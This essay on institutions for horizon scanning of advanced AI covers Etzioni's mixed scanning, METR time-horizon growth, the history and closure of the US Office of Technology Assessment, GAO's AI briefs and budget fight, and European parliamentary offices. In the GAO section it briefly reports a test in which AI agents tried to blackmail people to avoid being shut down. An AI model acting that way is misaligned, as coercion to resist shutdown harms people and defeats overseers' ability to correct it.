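# Institutions for broad horizon scanning of advanced AI

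## What is horizon scanning, and what would it have to cover for advanced AI?

Horizon scanning is the regular, wide search for early signs of developments that may need a decision, before anyone has asked about them. Health services do it for drugs still in trials, so that budgets and guidelines are ready when the drugs arrive. Defence ministries do it for weapons, and central governments do it for subjects ranging from pandemics to ageing populations. A small team spends most of its time reading journals, patents, company filings and trade news. It also talks to specialists, then discards nearly everything it finds and passes on a short list of developments that deserve a closer look.

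AI developers now release new frontier models (models at or near the highest general capability of their time) several times a year, and their effects reach ministries that rarely share what they learn. Different kinds of public body could monitor AI as a whole. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995 and could re-establish it. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Experts from many countries write the International AI Safety Report, the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, and many governments run foresight units, small teams that study the longer-term future for the rest of government. These bodies differ in who funds them, what information they can get and how quickly they publish, so some could scan all of AI and others could only contribute.

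### Scanning and its neighbours

The British government takes its definition of horizon scanning from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day. According to *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, from the UK Government Office for Science, it means examining information systematically to find threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the parliamentary term, early enough for policy to take account of them. That time limit suits pensions or sea defences but suits AI badly, because a British parliament can last five years and ChatGPT had not been released five years ago. Horizon scanning for AI has to search as widely for developments in the next few months as for those in the 2030s.

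Horizon scanners look for weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of a change that may later prove large. *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*, from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, advises looking for them in several domains at once, using a checklist (PESTLE) that runs from politics and economics to law and the environment. One example from AI is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020, which showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its developers add parameters, data and computing power. A careful reader had grounds to expect that companies would soon spend a great deal of money moving along that curve, and ChatGPT was released 34 months later. The signal is easier to recognize in hindsight, since thousands of other machine-learning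 papers appeared that year and most did not point to a large change.

Collecting signs is only part of the work. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019) distinguishes gathering intelligence, which includes scanning, from the sense-making that a foresight project also needs. It draws on a study for the European Commission of how projects elsewhere in the world combine the two. The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* similarly groups scanning with the tools for finding out what is changing, and scenario-writing with the tools for working out what the change means. A minister could not act on a list of five hundred signs about AI without an analysis of what they mean.

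People also confuse scanning with forecasting, technology assessment and model testing. Following one development through all four helps show how they differ. Suppose that some AI agents, which are systems that carry out long chains of actions with software tools, are becoming able to break into computer networks without human help.

A horizon-scanning analyst encounters a new development before it has a name. For example, she notices an odd result in a hacking competition, then a security firm's remark that some intrusion attempts now run faster than a person could type. Neither proves much, but she writes half a page to draw attention to them.

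Forecasters can estimate a probability once someone gives them a precise question, such as whether an AI agent will break into a specified type of network without human help before the end of next year. Later events will show how good the estimate was. But forecasters can't estimate the probability of something nobody has thought to ask about, so analysts have to come up with the questions.

Technology assessment informs decision-makers about a technology's likely effects and the policy options. The assessor would work out which hospitals and water companies are exposed, what better defences would cost, and how a law on patching deadlines compares with limits on who may use the strongest agents. Congress wanted this sort of work in 1972, when it asked its new Office of Technology Assessment for information on the "physical, biological, economic, social, and political effects" of technology.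 But the border with scanning is blurry. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) recounts that Congress also wanted "early indications" of good and bad effects, which sounds a lot like scanning, and it devotes an appendix to the dispute over what "technology assessment" means.

Model testers put one particular system on a simulated network and count how many steps of an attack it completes. This is called pre-deployment testing when an outside body does it before the developer releases the model. The result is the most exact of the four and also the narrowest, since it holds for that model, with those tools, on that network. Testers would not learn from it that a criminal group had come close to the same result with an older model and better software around it.

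### Etzioni's two cameras

Nobody has the resources to do a wide search thoroughly. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni addressed this problem in a 1967 article for the *Public Administration Review* that proposed "mixed scanning". At the time, rationalists wanted officials to survey every option and its consequences before choosing, while incrementalists preferred small adjustments to existing policy. Etzioni later wrote in *Mixed-Scanning Revisited* that the rationalist programme was utopian because nobody has the resources it requires. He also argued that incrementalism misses chances for significant innovation and ignores how often small decisions happen inside a large one. For example, after the United States decided, under the Truman Doctrine, to contain the Soviet Union, it made many small decisions about Greece, Turkey and Iran that make sense only as part of that larger decision.

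Etzioni explained his alternative with the example of a worldwide weather-watching system that uses satellites. A rationalist would photograph every part of the sky in fine detail, as often as possible, and would end up with pictures that cost too much to analyse and exceeded anyone's capacity to act on them. An incrementalist would watch the places where storms had formed recently, and perhaps a few nearby regions, and would miss a storm that formed elsewhere. Etzioni proposed two cameras, a wide-angle one that covers the entire sky in little detail and a close-up one for areas where the wide-angle pictures show something that merits a closer look.

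A broad scan has to come before detailed studies because it helps a team decide what to study. Suppose a team lists fifty developments in AI that might matter, and that a full study of one takes two person-years while a shallow look takes two days. Full studies of all fifty would take a hundred person-years. Shallow looks at all fifty would take a hundred working days, and if the team then studied the three most worrying in full, the total would be about six and a half person-years. The scan would account for well under a tenth of that. A team that skipped it would still have to pick three developments, and would do so by habit or under pressure from the most vocal committee chair.

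*Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) includes rules for dividing resources between the wide-angle and close-up cameras and for changing the division as the situation changes. The 1967 article recommends widening the search from time to time to check for remote but obvious dangers. (Etzioni's "scanning" also includes drawing conclusions, so it covers the sense-making that Cuhls treats separately.) By Etzioni's own account, the idea attracted plenty of discussion and many applications but very little empirical research, so it is a sensible way to divide labour but hardly a proven one. He also conceded in 1967 that a wide-angle camera will miss trouble that shows up only in close-up. This matters more for AI than for weather, because some of the most important facts about a model appear only when somebody with access to it runs the right test, often before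 the public knows the model exists. A scanner of AI therefore needs to look closely and routinely at some places where the wide view shows nothing.

### What the wide camera would cover

For advanced AI, the whole sky comes to about eight subjects.

- Capabilities: what the best models can do, how reliably and at what price, and how soon small cheap models can do the same. Benchmarks, the standard test sets of the field, belong here, and so do surprises that no benchmark was looking for.
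- Compute and money: chip shipments, data-centre construction, electricity contracts, investment. These are hard to hide, and they give early notice, because a developer has to pay for a training run before anyone sees the model.
- Deployment: who uses the systems, for what, and with how much freedom to act unsupervised. One bank that lets an agent move money matters more than a hundred that let one draft emails.
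- Incidents: failures and near misses, including the ones inside a developer's own tests. Companies have reasons to keep these quiet, so a year without reports proves little.
- Misuse: fraud, hacking, fake intimate images, attempts to get help with weapons. Police and intelligence services hold much of the evidence.
- Labour: hiring, pay and the content of jobs, especially for people at the start of their careers. Official statistics arrive late; job advertisements arrive early.
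- State competition: export controls, military purchasing, subsidies, espionage. A government's belief that a rival is about to pull ahead could change policy faster than any actual capability does.
- The behaviour of developers: whether companies keep their safety commitments or quietly rewrite them, whether they delay releases, which staff leave, and how long they keep their strongest model to themselves.

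The choice of subjects is a judgement call. PESTLE would list law and the environment separately, and someone could make a fair case for adding education. The list is useful mainly because developments in different subjects can matter in combination. A price cut, a modest gain in capability and a cluster of strange fraud reports are each unremarkable, so three agencies that each saw only one of them would file it away. A team that saw all three in the same month might conclude that criminals can now afford something that used to cost too much.

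### Four tests of a scanner

Independence means freedom from the bodies that a scanner watches and advises. For AI, those are governments, AI companies and the scanner's own host body. A scanner can be independent of one but not the others. A panel of professors, for example, may owe nothing to any ministry and still depend on company research grants. Independence usually depends on who appoints the leaders, who pays, who can delay or edit a publication, and who controls access to information. Control of information is easy to overlook. In a 1963 speech quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. AI developers are in much the same position today, because they know the most about their unreleased models and have the most to gain from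 selling them.

A horizon scanner needs staff who understand AI well enough to spot mistakes and exaggerated claims. Those staff also need access to the technology, above all to unreleased models. Without that access, even excellent staff will learn about new capabilities at the same time as customers.

Speed also has two parts, lag and frequency. Lag is the time between an event or question and the scanner's published account of it. Frequency is how often the scanner publishes such accounts. Breadth is how many of the eight subjects the scanner looks at and whether it may choose them itself. A body that waits for requests can produce excellent technology assessments, but it cannot scan, because scanning starts before anyone has asked.

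Research on scientific advice gives some reason to think these are the right tests. Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, found that efforts to put science to use are more likely to be effective when they manage the boundary between knowledge and action in ways that raise the salience, credibility and legitimacy of the information together. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines information as salient if it bears on what its users need to decide, credible if it meets accepted scientific standards, and legitimate if the people who produced it were fair and unbiased and took account of the values and interests at stake.

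A scanner's credibility comes mostly from its expertise. Speed and breadth make it salient, because a correct account of the wrong subject, or of last year's models, is irrelevant to current decisions. Independence supports legitimacy but does not guarantee it, because a panel could be independent of every government and company and still look illegitimate to countries that had no say in it.

The criteria also conflict with each other. An earlier working paper by the same group, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, covers trade-offs and thresholds among them. Access to unreleased models makes an AI scanner more credible, but companies grant much of that access voluntarily, and a scanner that fears losing it may soften its findings or appear to. Slow review improves the science but makes the findings less salient. Information also has to be salient enough, credible enough and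 legitimate enough at once, so strength on one of the four tests does not make up for failure on another. For example, a report that arrives after the vote fails on salience even if the staff are excellent.

*Volcano alert level systems* credits Cash and colleagues with more than thirty case studies and takes them to show that boundary-spanning institutions have been necessary for scientific knowledge to be usable. Cash and colleagues' 2003 wording, "more likely to be effective", is weaker and safer. Their work concerned sustainable development, so applying it to AI is an analogy, though a fairly close one, since officials in both fields depend on technical knowledge they cannot check themselves. Even usable advice can go unused, because officials must either act early on thin evidence or wait for clear evidence and risk acting too late.

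### How far AI moves during one report

Speed is the easiest of the four tests to quantify. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes 50% of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon doubles every 4.2 months when the required success rate is 80%. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a doubling time of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

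If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. With a four-month doubling time, it grows by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, during work on a two-month brief. The factor is 2^3, or 8, for a yearly report and 2^4.5, or about 23, for an 18-month study, the usual length of a full assessment at the old US office. If agents could manage a two-hour task when work began, they could manage tasks of just under three hours when the brief came out, 16 hours when the yearly report did, and 45 hours, more than a working week, when the study did.

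The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

| Doubling time | 2-month brief | Yearly report | 18-month study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.2 times | 3.6 times | 7 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 89 days | 1.6 times | 17 times | 71 times |

Even on the slowest estimate, agents have become seven times more capable by this measure than those the long study describes. The two-month brief remains current on all three estimates.

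How often a report is published matters as much as its lag. If a yearly report stops collecting evidence two months before publication, that evidence is two months old when the report appears and fourteen months old just before the next one. In fourteen months, the horizon grows about elevenfold at the four-month doubling rate. With a monthly bulletin and the same two-month lag, the evidence is never more than three months old, and the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7 in that time.

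Slow studies can still be useful. The time horizon measures only the length of mostly software-related tasks that an agent finishes at a stated success rate. It leaves out cost, and a 50% success rate is poor for anything that matters. It also leaves out nearly everything else on the list of eight, including misuse, jobs and what developers do in private. An analysis of who should be liable when an agent causes damage may stay sound through several doublings of the time horizon, while a chapter on what agents cannot yet do may be wrong before it is published.

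METR's time-horizon measure is also reaching its limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and it could report only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least that long. The growth factors for the newest models are therefore extrapolations from a trend that METR can no longer measure well at its upper end. A scanner that relied on this measure alone would be losing sight of the strongest systems, and would have to track them through less tidy evidence, such as incidents, deployment and companies' conduct.

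## What did the US Office of Technology Assessment do, and why was it closed?

The 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment defined its basic function as providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts of the applications of technology". The office began work in earnest in 1974, and Congress stopped its funding in 1995. It became good at long studies requested by committees, but it did little of the unprompted searching that a mandate to provide "early indications" seems to call for.

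### Why Congress wanted its own experts

During the 1960s, presidents asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing, new missiles and a supersonic airliner, and Congress had few scientists of its own to check the requests. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained in 1963 that members had to "take a great deal on faith". In the 1972 debate on creating the office, Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

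Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who introduced the first bill, wanted a body that would monitor new technologies and alert Congress to harm, above all to the environment. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (Kunkle, 1995) describes how this aim lost ground. Critics in industry mocked technology assessment as "technology arrestment". Larry Ruff, an economist, told Daddario's subcommittee that no committee could work out the effects of even an old technology, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Daddario replied that he had no plan to regulate every gadget. He and his allies then began to present the office mainly as a source of information for Congress, which was easier to defend.

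Congress's rivalry with the president also shaped the board. The original bill would have given it four members of the public appointed by the president, four members of Congress, the heads of two existing congressional agencies and the office's director. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, counted seven votes to four in the president's favour. The House replaced all the outsiders with representatives and senators. This made the office independent of the executive branch but wholly dependent on Congress. The House then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118.

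### Who controlled it, and what it could find out

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Technology Assessment Board in its final design consisted of six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, and the director as a non-voting member. The chair passed between the chambers every two years. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him sooner. By majority vote, it could issue subpoenas, which compel witnesses to appear and hand over documents. A majority of the full board was seven votes, so neither party could issue a subpoena alone.

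Only a congressional committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start a full assessment. A chair could pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member or from a majority of its members, but other members could not order one. An advisory council, made up of ten outsiders and the heads of the General Accounting Office (Congress's auditors, now the Government Accountability Office) and the Congressional Research Service, reviewed work when the board asked.

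Federal agencies had to give the office the information it requested. Congress gave it no similar right over companies, so its strongest tool for getting information from them was a subpoena from its board. Congress also banned the office from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so it had to work from other people's measurements. An office on the same terms today would depend on the institutes that test AI models.

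By custom, the office made no recommendations. Its reports set out several policy options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later explained that this approach appealed to Congress because many members want a trustworthy account of their choices but don't want experts to tell them what to do.

### How early warning became advice on request

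Daddario became the first director, but his idea of a monitoring body lasted little longer than the first few meetings. One of the office's first tasks was to survey congressional staff about what they wanted. When members of the advisory council began suggesting subjects in January 1974, Mosher, by then the board's vice-chair, warned them that Congress would rebel at any sign that the office was making policy.

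The next month Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the board, proposed a study of generic drugs to settle a dispute in his own health subcommittee. The board had planned to hear the council's views before approving any study, but the council was not due to meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings asked why they didn't just approve it, and Daddario gave way. Harold Brown, the council's chair, resigned in 1975.

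The second director, Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware and an active environmentalist, drew up his own list of subjects to study. He lasted barely a year, which Kunkle links to this bid for autonomy. John Gibbons, a physicist who took over in 1979 and stayed for 14 years, relied on an annual survey of committees' needs.

The office continued some scanning out of sight. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that the office's staff suggested subjects to committees, which then "requested" them. One Senate aide complained that the staff were always lobbying for requests. The director could also spend up to $30,000 exploring a subject without the board's approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, the office relied heavily on contractors for papers that scanned possible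 future paths in science and technology.

Even so, a staff member who noticed a development early had to find a committee chair willing to ask about it before a full study could begin. This process worked poorly for weak signals, because a development that already interests a committee chair is usually no longer a weak signal.

### One assessment from request to release

Warner counted 15 stages in a full assessment. The study of missile defence that the board ordered in March 1984 illustrates the main ones.

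1. **Request.** The office's staff talked with committee staff and wrote a proposal. An internal screening group considered how much Congress cared about the subject, how it would use the study and who had a stake in the answer. A House committee had asked for the missile study.
2. **Approval.** The board's criteria included whether the technology would have marked, imminent and possibly irreversible effects. Its meetings averaged less than an hour, and it usually approved proposals by acclamation because aides had already settled any disagreements.
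3. **Team and panel.** A typical team had a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. An outside panel of 12 to 20 people, drawn from science, industry, labour and consumer groups, usually met three times to criticise the work. The missile panel included Gerard Smith, a former arms negotiator, and a vice president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta.
4. **Research.** Contractors in universities and industry did large parts of the work, and staff questioned government agencies. In August 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (1984) wrote to thank the CIA for a meeting with its analysts about anti-satellite weapons, which formed part of the missile study.
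5. **Review.** As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might comment on a draft, and the project team decided which criticisms to accept. Panel members did not have to agree with the result. In its 1985 report on missile defence, the Office of Technology Assessment stated that taking part did not imply endorsement.
6. **Release.** The director received the final draft with a memo that listed the main criticisms and the team's answers. The board then took about two weeks to approve it, and Congress, the press and the public could read it.

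A full assessment took one to two years, produced a report of 200 to 300 pages and cost about $500,000 on average. The board's final review took only two weeks. Most of the time went to research, contracting and outside criticism, which also made the reports credible. The office could not have become much faster without shortening those stages.

### Output and quality

The office produced a total of about 750 full assessments, background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. Warner put the number of full reports at 15 to 20 a year in the early 1980s. If that rate held throughout the office's existence, full reports made up roughly half of the total. The subjects ranged widely. In its *Annual Report to the Congress for 1984*, Representative Morris Udall, then the board's chair, mentioned postal zip codes, airport delays and the space programme.

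Congress capped the office's permanent staff at 143 from fiscal 1985 onwards. The office reported 210 people in 1993, probably because that figure included contractors. Its annual budget rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to a peak of $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, but adjusted for inflation it was highest in 1992.

There is better evidence that the office's reports were good than that members used them. Praise from the office's own board counts for little, but some of its opponents also praised parts of it. Warner, while attacking the office, judged its quality controls as careful as those of the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Budget Office. Representative Ron Packard, the California Republican who led the case for closing it in the House, told members that it had "good, solid professionals".

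The office's influence on Congress is very difficult to trace because it offered options without choosing among them, so two members could rely on the same report and vote in opposite ways. The Congressional Research Service credits the reports with helping to shape laws on energy, the environment, health care and national security. But in 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on complaints that most of the studies ended up gathering dust in a warehouse, though he was speaking before Gibbons's reforms had taken hold.

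### The missile-defence paper and the charge of bias

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that would remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which journalists nicknamed "Star Wars". The office expected Congress to ask about it, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former employee who later became secretary of defense, to study whether such a defence was plausible. In this case the office did act as a horizon scanner, since it started work before any committee had asked. In November two senators, the Republican Larry Pressler and the Democrat Paul Tsongas, requested the paper for a hearing, and the office published it in April 1984.

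In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) looked at lasers, particle beams and other weapons that might destroy Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was so unlikely that neither the public nor the makers of national policy should count on one.

Much of Carter's argument concerned how the Soviet Union could respond. The American MX missile burned for three minutes, until it reached an altitude of about 200 kilometres. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile of about the same size, carrying 25% less payload, could finish burning in under a minute at 80 to 90 kilometres, inside the atmosphere, where some beams cannot penetrate. A fairly modest redesign would therefore take away most of the time available to the defence. Space weapons would also do nothing against bombers or cruise missiles.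 Carter gave the arguments on each side about the value of a partial defence and left the question open.

The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, saying it contained numerous errors. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts, who advised him to keep it. Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, and that one of them, the physicist Charles Townes, had publicly opposed the programme. A stronger objection would have been that another reviewer, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent, had apparently helped with the paper, since Carter gives him special thanks in the acknowledgements.

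A better test came from physicists whom the office had not chosen. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society reviewed the same kinds of weapon. Its summary in Physics Today (1987) stated that most of the crucial components needed to improve by several orders of magnitude, and that a decade or more of intensive research would be needed just to make an informed decision about the weapons. Later that year, in *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study*, Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) argued over whether this was too pessimistic. Gregory Canavan had already written a 70-page paper on the study for Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* accused the panel of ignoring recent progress, but called its work "basically good physics", as far as it went.

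The physicists' finding supports Carter's argument but doesn't prove it. They thought there was too little information to decide whether the weapons could work, whereas he argued that even working weapons would leave cities exposed. The United States still has no near-perfect missile defence 42 years later, which fits his judgement, though the Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could test that judgement.

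Carter expected the leading technologies to change, so his paper relied on properties that all the proposed systems shared. His descriptions of particular lasers have dated, but his point about cheap countermeasures still makes sense. An AI assessor could similarly separate claims about the current best model from claims about any agent with a network connection and a budget. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a follow-up, came closer to computing by examining software as well as weapons.

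The charge of bias is weak against Carter's conclusion but fairly strong against the way the office handled his paper. The paper cost $29,700, $300 below the sum that would have required the board's approval. Board members received it on a Monday, Pressler released it the next day, and on Wednesday Gibbons read long passages aloud at a Senate hearing. Commentators took the paper for the office's official verdict, although the board had never reviewed it. Its sentence about national policy also came close to the sort of recommendation that the office normally avoided. Warner's most serious accusation was that the paper had exposed military secrets, but Kunkle writes that this charge did not hold up.

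Warner wanted the board to approve every publication, each outside panel to have a veto, and agencies' comments to be printed in the back. These rules would have made the office look fairer but slowed it down. Carter's paper contained information up to 1 January 1984 and reached senators less than four months later, partly because it skipped steps that might have protected it from the controversy.

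More rules would not have settled what counts as a balanced panel. Warner counted about four critics of the programme for every sympathiser on the panel for the full missile study. But Carter believed that most informed specialists shared his view of a perfect defence. If he was right, a panel that reflected expert opinion would have looked biased to the White House, while an evenly split one would have misled Congress about what experts thought. Anyone choosing a panel on AI risk faces the same difficulty.

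### Slowness, duplication and a narrow clientele

The most frequent complaint, from supporters as well as opponents, was that the office was too slow. Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee from 1995, said that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Defenders pointed out that staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote shorter papers while the long studies were under way. Representative Rush Holt argued in 2006 that the reports had been so timely that many were still useful, but lasting usefulness doesn't show that they arrived in time for the votes they were meant to inform. In the 1970s, legislators had made the opposite complaint about the office under Daddario, that it produced too many short analyses. The complaint about slowness is fair for full assessments, and the office never solved the problem.

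Critics were saying that the office would duplicate other agencies' work before it was created. In 1972 H.R. Gross, an Iowa Republican, called it "one more boondoggling board" and suggested that the General Accounting Office hire a few people instead. Mosher had already argued in that debate that the General Accounting Office's auditors examined decisions after the fact, while the new office would look ahead. When Packard repeated the charge in 1995, Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the General Accounting Office employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' requests.

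After 1995, Congress briefly made more use of the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, then returned to its earlier level of use. The General Accounting Office published its pilot technology assessment only in November 2002. If other agencies had been doing the OTA's work, its closure should have left a smaller gap. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Congress may also just have wanted less of that work.

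Critics also said that the office answered mainly to its board and so served very few people. This was probably its most damaging weakness. In practice any member of Congress could ask for a briefing, a workshop or a background paper, but only a committee chair, the board or the director could initiate a full assessment. Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, resigned from the board in 1977 because she thought Kennedy dominated the office. Democrats controlled the House from the office's founding until January 1995, so when Republicans took the majority, none of them had been able to order an assessment as a House committee chair.

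### The closure

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, and their leaders soon announced that they intended to abolish the office. Walker said that if it survived, its studies would have to become shorter and more useful for annual spending decisions. Kunkle, writing before the final vote, thought a Republican Congress would close the office if it claimed a bolder role in technology policy, but that members would ask how it differed from the Congressional Research Service if it promised only quick and reliable information.

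Packard presented the closure as "legislative rightsizing". Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving most of the office's analysts and money into the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde, another Republican, supported the plan and told the House that it would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million while keeping the office's function. The Senate Appropriations Committee reported that the House had adopted a transfer, but objected that a merger would substantially harm the research service. No transfer took place. Congress gave the office $3.6 million for an orderly closure, and its funding ended in February 1996.

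The office's slowness does not explain why Congress closed it when it did. Members had complained about its long studies since the 1970s, yet Congress had kept raising its budget. The main change in 1995 was the party in control. In the House, Packard also argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that government was too big. The majority rejected a plan that would have saved about a third of the money and kept the analysts' work going.

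Partisan resentment does not fully explain the closure either. Houghton and Hyde were Republicans, Packard praised the staff, and the same Congress kept the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Research Service. The research service answered questions from individual members, so closing it would have inconvenienced hundreds of them. Few members would have noticed the loss of the Office of Technology Assessment in an ordinary week, which made it an easy target for a party that had promised to shrink government. The office was closed for political reasons, but it was vulnerable because it had few users. Its slowness probably contributed indirectly, because members who receive a report after the vote have little reason to defend the office that wrote it. Faster reports might have saved the office if they had attracted more users, but probably not if they had served only the same few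 chairs.

Congress stopped funding the office but did not repeal the law that created it. The relevant section still appears in a recent copy of the US Code (PolicyRisk, *Title 2, The Congress*), so Congress could reopen the office by appropriating money and appointing a new board. Several members have tried to revive it, and *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) renews the call because of AI.

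## Who assesses technology for legislatures now, and could a revived US office keep up with AI?

Congress now gets most of its technology assessment from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending on its behalf. GAO wrote occasional assessments after a 2002 pilot, and in January 2019 it gave the work to a dedicated team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team began with about 50 people and planned to grow to about 140. No law requires the team to exist. The comptroller general, who runs GAO, created it by reorganizing staff, and a successor could close it the same way.

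### What GAO has published on AI

The closest the team comes to horizon scanning is a series of two-page briefs on new technologies. It published one on generative AI in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, and one on AI agents in September 2025. In the second, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), the team explained how agents differ from chatbots and judged them to be limited to a few uses, such as software development and customer service. It cited a study in which the best agent completed about 30% of software tasks by itself. It also warned that criminals could use agents for cyberattacks, that agents in one test tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and that many existing tests do not suit agents because they ignore how agents interact with other systems. The brief ends with three questions for policymakers, on evaluation, monitoring and jobs.

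This was useful advance notice for a member of Congress who had never heard of agents, but it came too late to count as spotting a weak signal. Companies were already selling agents, and the brief's one outside reference dates from October 2024. The three questions have lasted better than the 30% figure, which aged quickly. If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every four months, it grew about thirteenfold between the brief's publication and December 2026.

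GAO does most of its longer work on AI in response to requests. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, sets out a framework for judging how competitive the United States is in AI, which GAO says it developed because it "was asked". The framework sorts the relevant factors into science and technology, human capital, governance, and economy. An analyst then picks an outcome, such as influence over technical standards, finds indicators for it, analyses the data and develops policy options. GAO left the ranking of countries to the framework's users, so a senator who wanted to know whether China was catching up would still need someone to do the analysis.

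GAO seems to number its jobs in the order it opens them. The framework has a lower job number than a report on how developers train and deploy generative AI, which GAO published in October 2024. If the numbering works that way, GAO began the framework before then and took at least 19 months to finish it, about as long as a full assessment took at the old Office of Technology Assessment.

Together, these products touch on most of the eight subjects that a scanner of AI would need to watch. GAO also assessed the commercial uses of generative AI in 2024 and its environmental and human effects in 2025. But each is a single study, and GAO has no regular bulletin that tracks changes in these subjects. The team can choose some of its own topics, which the old office rarely could, so it is free to scan, but it has mostly explained technologies that were already in the news.

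### A budget fight over something else

The team's funding depends on a dispute that has little to do with technology. GAO has accused the White House of breaking budget law by withholding money that Congress had appropriated. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a bill that would give GAO $611.9 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October. That is $200 million, or about a quarter, below the then-current level, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). GAO had requested $860 million and listed "emerging science and technology issues" among five priorities, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Pledges Fraud Battle, Tech Advances With Higher 2027 Budget*. Even the requested amount would have paid for 4.2% fewer staff than in 2026.

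Congress has not enacted the cut of a quarter, and it now looks unlikely to. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft, which would give GAO the full $860 million. The draft also leaves out a House provision that would stop the comptroller general from suing over withheld money without specific permission from Congress (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). None of the 12 annual spending bills had passed by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, and a stopgap holds most agencies near their 2026 levels until 11 December. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms. Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to chair the House Appropriations Committee, has called 11 of its 12 bills "deeply flawed" (Akin, 2026, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*).

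The choice of GAO's next head could matter more to the team than the budget. Gene Dodaro retired as comptroller general in December 2025, and his deputy, Orice Williams Brown, has been acting head since. The president has nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, which disputes GAO's authority. By law, a bipartisan panel from Congress recommends at least three candidates to the president, but that process broke down (Krawzak 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). FedScoop found no sign that Congress had sent a list (*White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*).

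A Senate committee has advanced Ueland's nomination, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, is keeping it out of a group vote with other nominees, according to *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026). Ueland might leave the technology team alone, but nothing in law would stop him from shrinking it or steering it away from subjects that embarrass the administration.

### How European parliaments do it

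Several European parliaments kept technology assessment offices while Congress had none. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, is best known for four-page briefings, many written by doctoral students on placements of a few months. It published an explainer on AI in December 2023 and a briefing on AI policy in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. POST has also done horizon scans, including one covering AI for the Parliament elected in 2024.

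The German Bundestag's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) was much quicker. At the research committee's request, it published a background paper on ChatGPT and similar models in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release and about two months before GAO's brief. A research institute in Karlsruhe operates the office under contract, so its staff do not work for the parties or the government. A full TAB study can still take two years, and members of the Bundestag decide which studies to commission.

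TAB also has a formal scanning process that resembles Etzioni's two cameras. Its analysts search widely and write profiles of a few pages on subjects that look promising, and a group of members from all the parties picks some for longer study. Members see the profiles before they have asked for anything, so the analysts, unlike the old American office's staff, do not need a sponsor for each idea.

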